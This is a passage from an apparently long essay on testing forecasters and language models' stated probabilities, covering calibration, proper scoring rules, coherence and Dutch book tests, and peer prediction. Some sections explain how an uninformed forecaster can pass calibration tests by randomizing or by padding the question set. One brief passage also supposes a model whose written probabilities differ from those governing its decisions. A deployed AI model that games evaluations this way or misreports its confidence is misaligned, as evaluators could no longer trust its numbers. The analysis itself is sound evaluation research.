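which is lowest when p = 1. It would pay to say 100% whenever a claim seemed more likely than not.

The Brier score can also be expressed in money. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a claim is true, its price is drawn at random between $0 and $1, and you buy it whenever the price is below your stated probability p. On average, you will do worse than someone who knew the outcome by (p − y)² / 2 dollars, where y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. This is half the Brier penalty. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) develops a way to compare forecasters that includes all proper scoring rules and all simple two-option decisions as special cases.

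Proper scores can disagree. Foster and Hart's *Proper Calibeating* describes two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom does at least as well as the other on the Brier score but worse on another proper rule. A single Brier score is also hard to interpret. Someone who says 50% for every toss of a fair coin will always score 0.25, although nobody could do better. Foster and Vohra's 2011 review explains that a tester would need to know in advance how unpredictable the events were to recognize the best possible score. Proper scores are therefore good for comparing forecasters on the same questions, but they can't show that a lone forecaster's probabilities are correct.

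Calibration has a fixed target of zero error, however unpredictable the events are. A common piece of advice combines the two ideas: make forecasts as informative as possible *subject to calibration*. For a calibrated forecaster, the discrimination term in Murphy's formula is just the variance of the stated probabilities, so

Brier score = base-rate uncertainty − variance of the stated probabilities

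In Chicago, base-rate uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is also the score of the forecaster who always says 20%. The forecaster who says 10% or 60% has forecasts with a variance of 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.04, which lowers the score to 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (DeGroot, 1987) similarly orders well-calibrated experts by how refined their forecasts are.

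The forecasts must be calibrated because anyone can spread out their numbers by saying 0% and 100% at random. But the advice doesn't mean that every calibrated forecaster is better than every miscalibrated one. If it did, then in Foster and Hart's alternating weather, a calibrated forecaster who always says 50% would rank above a miscalibrated one whose forecasts of 75% and 25% are far more useful.

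### Passing the test without knowing anything

Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about meteorology can be almost certain to end up calibrated on any sequence of weather by choosing probabilities partly at random. The randomness is necessary because, for any fixed rule without it, some sequence of weather would leave the forecasts miscalibrated.

Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, gives a version that uses only two forecasts, 25% and 75%. On so coarse a scale, the forecaster passes if it rains on at most half of the 25% days and at least half of the 75% days. She keeps two counts:

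- E is the number of rainy 25% days minus half of all the 25% days.
- D is half of all the 75% days minus the number of rainy ones.

If E is zero or less, she says 25%. If D is zero or less, she says 75%. If both are positive, she says 25% with probability D / (D + E) and 75% otherwise.

Suppose that it has rained on 24 of her 40 days at 25% and on 27 of her 60 days at 75%. Then E is 4 and D is 3, so she says 25% with probability 3/7 and 75% with probability 4/7. If it rains, E goes up by 1/2 in the first case, and D goes down by 1/2 in the second. Weighting each change by the present size of the count, she can expect

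4 × 1/2 × 3/7 − 3 × 1/2 × 4/7 = 0

If the day is dry, the signs reverse and the total is still zero. So whatever the weather, the expected value of E² + D², counting only positive errors, grows by at most 1/4 a day. After T days her errors will typically be no larger than √T / 2 days, or 1 / (2√T) as a share of all days. After 10,000 days that is half a percentage point. This holds even against an opponent who knows her rule and her whole record, as long as the opponent has to choose the day's weather before seeing her random choice.

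She can pass even Dawid's stricter tests, which also compare forecasts with frequencies on odd-numbered days, on days after rain and so on. In *Calibration with Many Checking Rules*, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra construct a single scheme that passes on every subsequence in any countable collection, whatever the data. The collection can include every selection rule that a computer program could carry out. Foster and Vohra stress in their review that this guarantee covers only past forecasts. At some distant date those forecasts will match the past frequencies, but this doesn't make the next forecast a good one.

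Foster and Hart conclude in *Calibeating* that we should judge expertise by the Brier score, not by calibration alone. On fair coin tosses, Pomatto's forecaster would get a Brier score of 0.3125, which is worse than the 0.25 that someone who always said 50% would get.

### Why other tests have the same weakness

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that the problem is not peculiar to calibration. It affects every test that meets two conditions:

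- The tester reaches a verdict after a finite number of forecasts.
- A forecaster who states the true probabilities is very likely to pass, whatever those probabilities are.

For any such test, a forecaster who knows only the test can pass with almost the same high probability on every sequence of outcomes by randomizing their forecasts in the right way. In *Calibration and Expert Testing*, Olszewski (2015) calls the research that followed "strategic hypothesis testing".

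The argument treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who decides how events unfold, perhaps at random. If the forecaster knew the opponent's plan, she could state the probabilities in it and, by the second condition, would very probably pass. A minimax theorem from game theory then implies that she has one randomized plan that works almost as well against every opponent. Keeping the test secret doesn't stop her, because she can treat a secret test as a random mixture of known ones, and the mixture meets the same two conditions.

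Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests that can reject a forecaster at some finite time but never have to declare a final pass. Their extension assumes that the tester looks only at the forecasts actually made, not at those the forecaster would have made if events had gone differently.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can fail

One way around the problem is to drop that requirement. In Pomatto's example, which builds on work by Dekel and Feinberg and by Olszewski and Sandroni, forecasters must give a complete theory in advance, with a probability for every possible sequence of white and black swans. There is always a number n so large that, under the theory, the chance of seeing n white swans in a row and a black one at some later point is less than 1%. The tester finds such an n and rejects the theory only if this pattern occurs.

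A forecaster who states the true theory will therefore fail less than 1% of the time. An ignorant forecaster might instead pick at random from a list of theories, each with its own n. If the number of white swans before the first black one equals the largest n on the list, every theory on the list fails. So no list is safe on all sequences. But that n may be enormous, and if every swan is white, every forecaster passes. A model that gives probabilities for a few hundred bills hasn't stated a complete theory anyway.

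Cheating may also take too much computation. Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test in which the outcomes can encode a number followed by its factors. A forecaster who doesn't know how the outcomes are generated could pass it only by factoring large numbers efficiently. Other researchers limit the theories that a forecaster may propose, but their tests then rely on assumptions about the world.

For real forecasters, the most practical solution is to compare rivals. Feinberg and Stewart's *cross-calibration* test checks each forecaster separately on each combination of forecasts, such as the days when Ann says 70% and Bob says 40%. Ann and Bob can't both match how often the event happens on those days, much as in Dawid's convergence argument. Someone who knows the true probabilities will pass, but an ignorant forecaster has no strategy that guarantees a pass.

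This works only if forecasters don't know in advance what their rivals will say. Suppose you pass a test by giving the actual history of ten days a higher probability than a rival whose forecast you already know. You can copy the rival's forecast, pick one of the 1,024 possible histories at random, set its probability to zero, and scale up the rest. You will then beat the rival unless the history you excluded is the one that happens. Pomatto uses a test like this to show how easily an uninformed forecaster can pass. The margin would normally be tiny, though, so it would not impress a tester who followed Shafer and measured how much a bet had multiplied its stake.

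Comparing forecasters may also fail to reveal that none of them knows the truth. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that several ignorant forecasters can, without coordinating, each pass a test meant to pick out a forecaster who knows the truth.

### Misleading records that nobody intended

Both Seidenfeld's misreporting and Foster and Vohra's procedure require a forecaster who knows how the test works and sees outcomes along the way. A language model that assesses all the claims at once doesn't get this feedback. It may still give nearly the same number to every claim, either because it can't tell which claims are more likely to be true or because its developer chose between versions by calibration error alone.

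People who don't try to game a calibration test often fail it badly. Foster and Vohra's review quotes Tetlock's results for political and economic pundits between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave rosy scenarios a 65% probability, but these came true 15% of the time. Pessimists gave bleak scenarios a 70% probability, but these came true 12% of the time. So we can still learn a lot from a bad result, even though a forecaster can get a good one without knowledge.

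A good result can also come from the choice of questions. Suppose a model gives every claim a 90% probability, and 80% of the hard claims and all of the easy ones are true. On a test that is half hard and half easy, the model will be perfectly calibrated. If four-fifths of the claims are hard, only 84% will be true, and the same model will look overconfident. A user couldn't learn from either result how far to trust the model on a hard claim, so the tester should report results for hard and easy claims separately.

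Adding questions can also hide errors. If a model is off by 10 points on average over 100 political claims, adding 900 fair coin tosses and having it assign 50% to each will lower its ECE to about 2 points. A forecaster who chooses the questions could do this deliberately, or someone might do it by accident while trying to build a large, varied question set.

The date of scoring can also affect which questions are counted. Suppose a model gives the probability that each of 100 bills will become law by 31 December, and 70 of them will, 35 by the end of June. The question about a bill is settled as soon as it becomes law, but if the bill is stuck in committee, the question stays open until the deadline. Unless some bills have been formally defeated, a tester who scores the settled questions in July will find that all 35 bills became law. A model that gave every bill a 99% chance would then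 look almost perfectly calibrated, but by the end of the year its probabilities would be 29 points too high.

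## How probabilities can be tested without outcomes

Checking a model's calibration on 100 bills means waiting until they pass or fail, but some errors can be found as soon as the model answers. Suppose it gives a 70% probability that our bill will become law by 31 December and, in a separate conversation, a 40% probability that it won't. Exactly one of these will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. They add up to 110%, so we know in March that at least one is wrong.

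A language model's stated probabilities can be tested without outcomes by checking whether they are consistent with the laws of probability. This coherence test is the main alternative to calibration.

### The Dutch book theorem

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 70% and 40% for the two possible results of a vote on a bill. Someone who used these probabilities as prices for tickets that pay $1 would buy a ticket on each result for a total of 70 + 40 = 110 cents. Exactly one ticket would pay out, so the buyer would lose 10 cents whichever result occurred.

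Suppose we have a finite list of events whose logical relations we know, and a probability for each. De Finetti proved that there is a way of betting at prices set by these probabilities that makes money in every possible outcome if and only if the probabilities are incoherent, meaning that no probability distribution over the outcomes yields all of them.

One half of the proof starts with numbers that come from a single distribution. Every bet then has an expected gain of zero under that distribution, and so does every combination of bets. A combination that made money in every outcome would have an expected gain above zero, so there can't be one.

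For the other half, we write each outcome as a list of ones and zeros. The bill has two outcomes, (1, 0) if it passes and (0, 1) if it fails. The coherent pairs of probabilities are the points on the line between them, and the model's pair, (0.7, 0.4), lies off that line. With more events, the line becomes a solid shape with flat sides, and a plane can separate the shape from any point outside it. The coefficients of the plane are the stakes of the winning bets.

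De Finetti also had an argument based on accuracy instead of money. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, explain that the two arguments lead to the same concept of coherence. If we change the model's 70% and 40% to 65% and 35%, the sum of the two Brier penalties falls from 0.25 to 0.245 if the bill passes, and from 0.85 to 0.845 if it fails. The new pair is more accurate in both cases, so we can recommend it without knowing the outcome. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove a general theorem for proper scoring rules, which states that a set of forecasts is incoherent if and only if some other set scores better whatever happens.

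### Betting against language models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used de Finetti's theorem to test 15 models on stock returns. They measure incoherence by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee for each unit staked:

guaranteed profit = max over bets b of [ min over outcomes j of Σ_i b_i × (M_ij − p_i) ]

Here p_i is the model's probability for event i, M_ij is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't, and b_i is the stake on event i, which is negative for a bet against it. The absolute values of the stakes can add up to at most 1.

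In their example, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return in one range, 0.3833 to a return in the range next to it, and 0.8167 to a return in either. The first two numbers add up to 0.7833, so the third is 0.0334 too high to fit them. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each of the two ranges and sell a third of a ticket on their union. If the return falls in either range, the bettor receives a third of a dollar and pays out a third of a dollar, and otherwise no money changes hands. The bettor keeps the difference in price:

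(0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833) / 3 ≈ 0.011

This profit also measures how far the three numbers are from being coherent. To make them coherent, we would have to change at least one of them by 0.011 or more.

The main test covered 100 stock-days, each pairing one stock with one date in late 2025. Each prompt gave the stock's previous 60 daily returns, without its name, and asked the model to forecast the next day's return. Andrews and Sarkar divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, and asked the model about each event in a separate session. Including the variations described below, they collected 365,100 answers.

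The most coherent model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, had 0.199, about a hundred times as much, so making its 14 probabilities for a typical stock-day coherent would have required moving at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. The models' Brier scores differed far less, from 0.197 to 0.216. Andrews and Sarkar could tell the two models apart in 101 of the 105 possible pairs by guaranteed profit, but in only 32 by Brier score.

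Part of this contrast comes from the task. Nobody can predict tomorrow's stock returns well, so chance accounts for most of every model's Brier score, whereas the guaranteed profit would be zero for a coherent model. Still, the contrast shows that a coherence test can find differences between models that would take far more data to find from outcomes.

The two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean the same order. Some correlation is expected because incoherence makes a Brier score worse, as the example of 65% and 35% showed. Some of the models may also have seen the returns in their training data, which would affect their accuracy scores. The result is encouraging, but it comes from 15 models on one kind of question.

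### What changes a model's coherence

Andrews and Sarkar tested variations of the question on GPT-OSS-120B, including a set that added a note from the person asking, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" or a remark about having had coffee. Most of the notes made the answers significantly less coherent, and the worst raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold. The largest effects came from a note expressing optimism and one in which the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of 70%. A number in a note could cause this incoherence. If the note pulls every answer towards 70%, the probabilities of an event and its opposite will add up to more than 1.

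Adding a news headline about the company increased incoherence, and so did telling the model to count past returns in each range and start from those frequencies. Giving the model the frequencies directly reduced incoherence.

Incoherence also grew when the questions had more logical connections, for example when they covered two stocks together. Adding questions can raise the maximum profit but never lower it, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of the same size. The more closely linked sets were still less coherent.

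Asking about all 14 events at once almost eliminated the problem, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same all five times. So the model could give consistent probabilities when asked all the questions together, but people who ask one question at a time don't benefit from this.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, compared two models on 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one is correct. One model, Jev, returns a probability instead of text. The other, Qwen3.8-27B, is an ordinary language model, for which they recorded both the token probability of "yes" and the probability it wrote out. For each label, they asked whether it was true that the label applied and whether it was true that it did not. This gave 480 pairs of probabilities, and each pair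 should add up to 1.

| Probability | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Pairs with both above 50% | Pairs with both below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, written out | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |
| Qwen, token probability | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |

Qwen rejected both a statement and its denial in about four pairs out of ten when judged by its token probabilities, but more often accepted both when judged by its written probabilities. A coherence score evidently depends on how the probabilities are obtained as well as on the model.

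The study also shows that checking probabilities for coherence can reveal some calibration errors without outcomes. Exactly one of the three labels is correct for each item, so a third of the statements of the form "the label is X" must be true. Jev's three probabilities for an item added up to 1.14 on average, or 38% per statement, so they were too high overall, whichever labels are correct.

Training a model to forecast better doesn't reliably make its probabilities coherent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that this training reduced a small model's guaranteed losses by 15% across a set of coherence checks. But the losses rose by 46% on the simplest check, which tests whether the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1.

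### What a coherence test can't show

A coherent set of probabilities can be entirely wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No set of bets guarantees a profit against this forecaster, but anyone who bets against the forecast will almost certainly win.

An incoherent set of answers also doesn't show which answer is wrong. If the model gives our bill a 70% chance of passing and a 40% chance of failing, either number or both could be wrong. Changing them to 65% and 35% guarantees a slightly better Brier score, but if the committee's chair has promised to block the bill, 10% and 90% might be far better.

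In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether making a model's forecasts consistent improves them. They wrote ten checks, including one that the probability of A times the probability of B given A should equal the probability of both. Models that did better on the checks tended to have better Brier scores on questions that had resolved. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, while others were not very informative. They then built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers to make them consistent. It did better on the checks it was built to satisfy, but not on other checks. Its forecasts were no more accurate, so consistency may be a sign of a good forecaster without being the cause of its accuracy.

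A model can also become coherent in bad ways. If it says 50% to every claim and every denial, it passes the check on denials. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained language models against an opponent that looked for guaranteed profits. The opponent's profits from claims and their denials fell about a hundredfold, but half of the training runs ended with a model that gave uninformative answers. Adding a calibration term prevented this. A larger model reached near-zero incoherence but was almost totally confident on most questions, which Dragonevskiy regards as partly degeneration.

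A model may also fail a coherence test because its confidence was measured badly. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) measured confidence as the share of repeated runs that gave the same answer. For 31% of two-step questions, the model was more confident about the whole question than about the second step when given the answer to the first, although the second step alone can't be harder. They point out that either the model's beliefs are incoherent or the share of runs doesn't measure them.

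Passing a coherence test is weak evidence for a set of probabilities, but failing one proves that they can't all be right. Calibration can miss such failures. The forecaster who gave 50% to "rain or snow" and 30% to "rain, snow or hail" had a perfectly calibrated record, yet anyone could have bought the second ticket for 30 cents, sold the first for 50, and been sure of making at least 20 cents a day. I think this is enough to reject the claim that calibration is the only test, although coherence can't replace it.

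### Why a calibration curve can break coherence

The two tests can conflict. Suppose a committee will pass a bill unchanged, pass it with amendments or reject it, and the model gives each outcome a probability of 1/3. In the past, claims it gave a probability of 1/3 came true only 25% of the time, so we correct all three numbers to 0.25. They now add up to 0.75 instead of 1. If a ticket that pays $1 when its outcome happens were sold at each of these prices, a bettor could buy all three for 75 cents and be certain of receiving $1.

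The record could be free of mistakes. If it had consisted only of complete sets of three options, exactly one in three would have come true, and no correction would have been needed. The 25% must come partly from other claims, and the correction treats these three as if they were the same as those claims.

We could divide the corrected numbers by 0.75 so that they add up to 1 again, but that returns each to 1/3 and undoes the correction.

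Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, gave an early version of the theorem behind this example. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, set out a short proof. Let f be a calibration curve that replaces every stated probability p with f(p), whatever the claim is about. Suppose that the probabilities are coherent both before and after the correction, and that we can find n events of which exactly one will happen and which all have the same probability, 1/n. After the correction they still have to add up to 1, so

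n × f(1/n) = 1, and therefore f(1/n) = 1/n

Now take the claim that one of the first k of these events will happen. Its probability was k/n, and after the correction it must be the sum of k corrected probabilities, so

f(k/n) = k × f(1/n) = k/n

If we can do this for every n, the curve leaves every fraction between 0 and 1 unchanged, so any correction that changes these probabilities will make some coherent set of them incoherent.

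We can miss the problem if we look only at yes-or-no questions. A curve that moves every probability halfway to 50% turns 70% and 30% into 60% and 40%, which still add up to 100%. But it turns three probabilities of 1/3 into three of about 42%, which add up to 125%.

The theorem applies only when a correction depends solely on the original number, so other corrections are still possible. Kadane and Fischhoff give the example of a forecaster who predicts rain too often. We can lower an 80% chance of rain to 70% and raise the 20% chance of no rain to 30%, but we can't also lower all other 80% probabilities to 70%. The theorem also assumes that the original numbers were coherent, and language models' numbers often aren't. Correcting such numbers may well make them more useful.

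It is therefore fine for a user to change the model's 70% to 60% for a single bill. It is risky to apply the same correction curve to several linked answers and then combine the results, for example to compare the expected costs of a bill's three possible outcomes. It would be safer to correct the set as a whole and check the correction on questions of the same kind. Kadane and Fischhoff warn that people's probabilities tend to be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, so a curve from one set of questions can move the answers to another in the wrong direction.

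### Claims that no record can test

Coherence tests are most valuable where outcomes come too late. For example, nobody can wait a hundred years to see how many people pandemics kill before deciding how much to spend on preventing them. Coherence tests also help with very rare events, because testing calibration on those would take far too many resolved claims.

Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's return 2, 5 and 10 years after the original date. The guaranteed profits averaged between 0.0070 and 0.0080, more than three times the figure for the next day's return. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks that anyone can use now, on questions that resolve by the end of 2028. They suggest that the link they found between coherence and accuracy may also hold over longer periods, but nobody can confirm this until the questions resolve.

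Coherence also connects long-term probabilities with short-term ones. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance of nuclear war in any given year, as long as there has been none before. To be coherent, it must give a probability of 1 − 0.99⁷⁵, or about 53%, to a nuclear war within 75 years. If it gives 10% when asked directly, at least one of its answers has to change, but a coherence test can't show which.

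For rare events, the choice of inconsistency measure matters. If a model gives an event a 0.1% chance of happening and a 99% chance of not happening, its second answer implies a 1% risk, ten times as high as its first. The guaranteed profit from betting on this inconsistency is only 0.0045 per unit staked, the same as for answers of 50% and 49.1%. Paleka and colleagues use a measure based on a market whose prices respond to the logarithm of the probability, and by that measure the first inconsistency is nearly 60 times as serious as the second.

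### Predicting other forecasters

Another approach is to compare a forecaster with other forecasters. One reason to do this with human experts is that a proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if someone eventually pays the reward. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of an adviser estimating the risk that a firm will go bankrupt. A bankrupt firm won't pay the adviser, so the adviser does best by reporting a risk of zero. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) also argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential threats.

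Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts. The organizer recruits forecasters with good records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each forecaster more the closer their answer is to the other group's median. If you expect the other group to work hard and judge well, your best prediction of their answer is your own best estimate of the truth.

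In their first study, 1,284 people answered ten forecasting questions. One group was scored against the outcomes, a second was scored against the forecasts of a team of "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments, and a third had no incentive to be accurate. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting the forecasts of people they had reason to think were better informed than themselves, so the study doesn't show how well two equally skilled groups would do.

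In the second study, two teams of skilled forecasters estimated how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams largely agreed, but nobody can observe how many people would have died under the policies not chosen, so the study could measure only their agreement.

Forecasters can also agree because none of them did any research. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Careful research would lead them to 500 million, and a quick search to 100 million. If all three answer zero without doing any research, they match perfectly and win the same prize as if they had all researched carefully. The remedy is to include at least one forecaster whom the others know to be diligent.

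Another difficulty is that someone who has read an important article in a language few others understand would lose money by using that private knowledge. Karger and colleagues reply that if the other team is large, someone on it will probably have found the article too. If each of its 50 members has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the chances may not be independent, and a team whose members all read the same sources could easily miss it.

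### Peer prediction

*Peer prediction* asks people only for their own judgement and calculates what it implies about the judgements of others. Suppose that half of the papers submitted to a journal are good, and that each reviewer independently judges a paper correctly 80% of the time. A reviewer who likes a paper should think it 80% likely to be good, and should therefore expect another reviewer to like it with probability

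0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Suppose a reviewer who likes a paper should expect another reviewer to like it with probability 0.68, and a reviewer who dislikes it should expect this with probability 0.32. Each reviewer says whether they like the paper, and the editor enters the matching probability as their forecast. Once another reviewer has reported, the editor gives the forecast a Brier penalty. If the others are honest, a reviewer who likes the paper expects a penalty of 0.22 for saying so and 0.35 for pretending to dislike it. Honest reports therefore have a lower expected penalty, even if nobody ever finds out how good the paper was.

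However, if all the reviewers agree to praise every paper, each gets a penalty of only (1 − 0.68)² ≈ 0.10. In an experiment that Lehmann describes, players of a simple peer prediction game soon coordinated on false reports that paid better, while players who received a fixed fee were more truthful. The game made this easy because people played many rounds and honest reports took no effort.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding honest answers that nobody can verify, and concluded that the evidence for them is still too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. He discusses only one attempt to study peer prediction for long-term forecasts, and its participants did worse than random guessing.

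These methods can make people think harder and report what they believe, but they can't correct an error that everyone shares. This limit is likely to be more severe for language models. Two copies of one model will usually give similar answers, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text. If ten models put the risk of some catastrophe this century at 2%, that may be little more informative than a single estimate. Agreement between forecasters who reached their answers from different evidence would count for more, but we would still be relying on how well they had forecast questions that did resolve.

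## Whether a model's number reports a belief

Suppose two language models both give our bill a 70% chance of becoming law. One would use the same estimate if someone asked it to bet on the bill or to advise a company that the bill affects. The other writes "70%" because a good political forecaster would probably write that number at this point in the text, and nothing else it does depends on the number. If the forecaster it imitates is calibrated, the second model's numbers will be calibrated too.

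Whether a number is accurate and whether it expresses a state of the model are separate questions. Stephanie Lin and colleagues warned in 2022 that "a model could be calibrated by simply imitating a calibrated individual", a warning that Keeling and Street quote in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024).

Conversely, someone can sincerely believe claims to degree 0.9 when only 60% of them are true. Yamin, Tang and colleagues point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) that a model's number can differ from the probability that governs its decisions. For example, *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, might teach a model to write distorted probabilities while its decisions still reflect better ones.

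A calibration test compares numbers with outcomes, so it can't detect a model that only imitates reports of belief. To detect one, we have to compare the number with the model's other behaviour or with what happens inside the model.

### Keeling and Street's three claims

Researchers who test language models often write that a model is, say, 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Keeling and Street defend three claims about such statements:

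- Researchers generally mean them literally, as descriptions of the model's degrees of belief.
- It is plausible that models have degrees of belief, but the evidence is inconclusive.
- Even if models have them, the usual ways of measuring them may be so unreliable that the statements are generally false.

The case for the literal reading rests partly on ruling out other readings. A statement about who directed a film isn't shorthand for a statement about which token comes next. Many researchers also want models to be honest about how confident they are, not just to give users useful numbers, and that goal makes sense only if models have some confidence.

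Keeling and Street set aside models' own reports when considering whether models have degrees of belief. A model learns to write "I'm fairly sure" from text by people who were fairly sure, and it could do this without having any degree of belief. A more promising argument is that degrees of belief would explain what models can do. For instance, models can move through a simulated environment with commands such as "move left" and then describe it in detail. They may have internal states that correspond to more or less confidence about where things are, or they might instead rely on statistical patterns in language.

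Researchers have also trained *probes* to predict whether a statement is true. A probe is a small separate program that takes as input a model's internal numbers as the model processes the statement. The probes do better than chance, so the internal numbers contain information about truth. Keeling and Street reply that this information need not be a belief. If a model had desires that happened to be stronger for true statements, a probe could do just as well by detecting those desires. A state that only marked statements as true or false would not come in degrees.

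### Asking, repeated sampling and token probabilities

The simplest way to measure a model's degree of belief is to ask the model for it. Keeling and Street object that the model draws its tokens at random, so the number it writes is one of several it could have written. If its degree of belief is 70% and it might write 65%, 70% or 75%, whether it reports the right number is a matter of chance. This objection doesn't seem strong by itself, because people's answers vary too, and a slightly erratic thermometer still measures temperature. Keeling and Street accept that many reports together might be informative. If most of 100 answers lie between 93% and 97%, it is plausible that the model's degree of belief is about 95%.

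Another method is to ask a yes-or-no question many times and count the answers. The count depends on settings that the user chooses, including temperature and *top-p*. Top-p limits the draw to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. If "Yes" has a probability of 73% and "No" has 27%, a top-p of 0.7 leaves only "Yes", so the model will give that answer every time. A degree of belief, if the model has one, should not depend on these settings.

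Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1, which is the usual value in training, and a top-p of 1, which excludes no tokens. These choices have a rationale, but Keeling and Street still know of no mechanism that would make the share of yes answers a reliable sign of a degree of belief.

Temperature also affects written numbers, though often less. If a model writes 70% most often, and 65% and 75% equally often, a higher temperature will scatter its answers more widely but leave their average at 70%.

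Token probabilities don't require repeated runs, but they apply to tokens, whereas degrees of belief apply to claims. The probability of "Yes" is too low as a measure of belief, because the model could also agree by writing "sure" or "absolutely". We can add up the probabilities of all the words for agreeing, and do the same for disagreeing, but the two totals won't add up to 100% because some probability will go to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". We can correct for this by dividing each total by their sum, but that leaves out "probably" and "perhaps", which do express an attitude to the claim. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 70% and "probably" a probability of 12%, there is no obvious way to combine them into a degree of belief.

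Questions that mean the same thing, such as "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed ...", can also produce different token probabilities, so any formula that derives a model's belief from these probabilities has to favour one wording over the others.

### What a state needs in order to be a belief

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend a formula very close to the one that Keeling and Street reject. They consider how a model would continue after the question "Is it the case that p?" and define

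degree of belief in p = A / (A + D)

where A is the total probability of all the answers that affirm p, and D is the total for all those that deny it. If affirmations have a probability of 0.56, denials have 0.24, and the remaining 0.20 goes to replies that avoid the question, the model's degree of belief is 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.7.

The definition leaves out answers such as "I am quite sure that p" so that we can ask whether a model's expressions of certainty match its degrees of belief. That would be difficult if those expressions helped to determine the degrees of belief. This is a fair answer to the complaint about "probably", but it makes the definition depend partly on how we want to use it.

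The formula allows a model's degrees of belief to be incoherent. Judging by its token probabilities, Qwen3.8-27B often rejected both a statement and its denial. Under the formula, this would mean that the model's beliefs were incoherent rather than badly measured.

A more serious problem could arise if training rewards a model for the share of its yes-or-no answers that are correct. Such a model should learn to put almost all the probability on "yes" whenever a claim is 70% likely. The formula would then make its degree of belief nearly 1, even if it writes "70%" when asked for a number. Hofweber and colleagues also say that their definition covers only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, so it would fail for a model that can lie.

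Hofweber and colleagues don't think that every language model can have beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant has made no mistake. If a developer has trained a model only to predict text, the function of its internal states is to help with that, and a false picture of the world would not be defective if it improved the predictions. Such states may represent the world without being beliefs. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers could give them the further function of being true, and so could connecting the model to a camera or training it on texts that the developer selected for their truth. Hofweber and colleagues admit that human raters reward what they *believe* to be true, which may not be connected closely enough to the truth.

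Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, put less weight on the goal of training. Evolution favoured reproduction, not truth, but people still track the truth in many areas because it helps them. A text predictor might do so for a similar reason. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore ask whether a model has an internal representation that does the work of a belief, and they propose four criteria:

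- *Accuracy*: the representation generally distinguishes true claims from false ones.
- *Coherence*: its verdicts on logically related claims fit together.
- *Uniformity*: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it when producing its output.

A representation can meet each of these criteria more or less fully, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief. The criteria work best together, because a probe might find a signal that separates true from false statements very well but has no effect on what the model writes.

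Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside models because the methods economists use with people don't carry over. An experimenter can pay a person according to their Brier score, but a model can't receive the money and may not want it. Their other reason, that models did very little that could reveal a belief, has become weaker since 2024. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) describes systems that write and run code and carry out multi-step plans, so there is now much more behaviour to study.

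### Beliefs as predictors of behaviour

*Interpretationism*, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, makes behaviour the test of belief. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) defines it roughly as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if we can explain its behaviour well by supposing that it has them and is rational. A good explanation must be considerably simpler than the alternatives and accurately predict what the system would do in many other circumstances.

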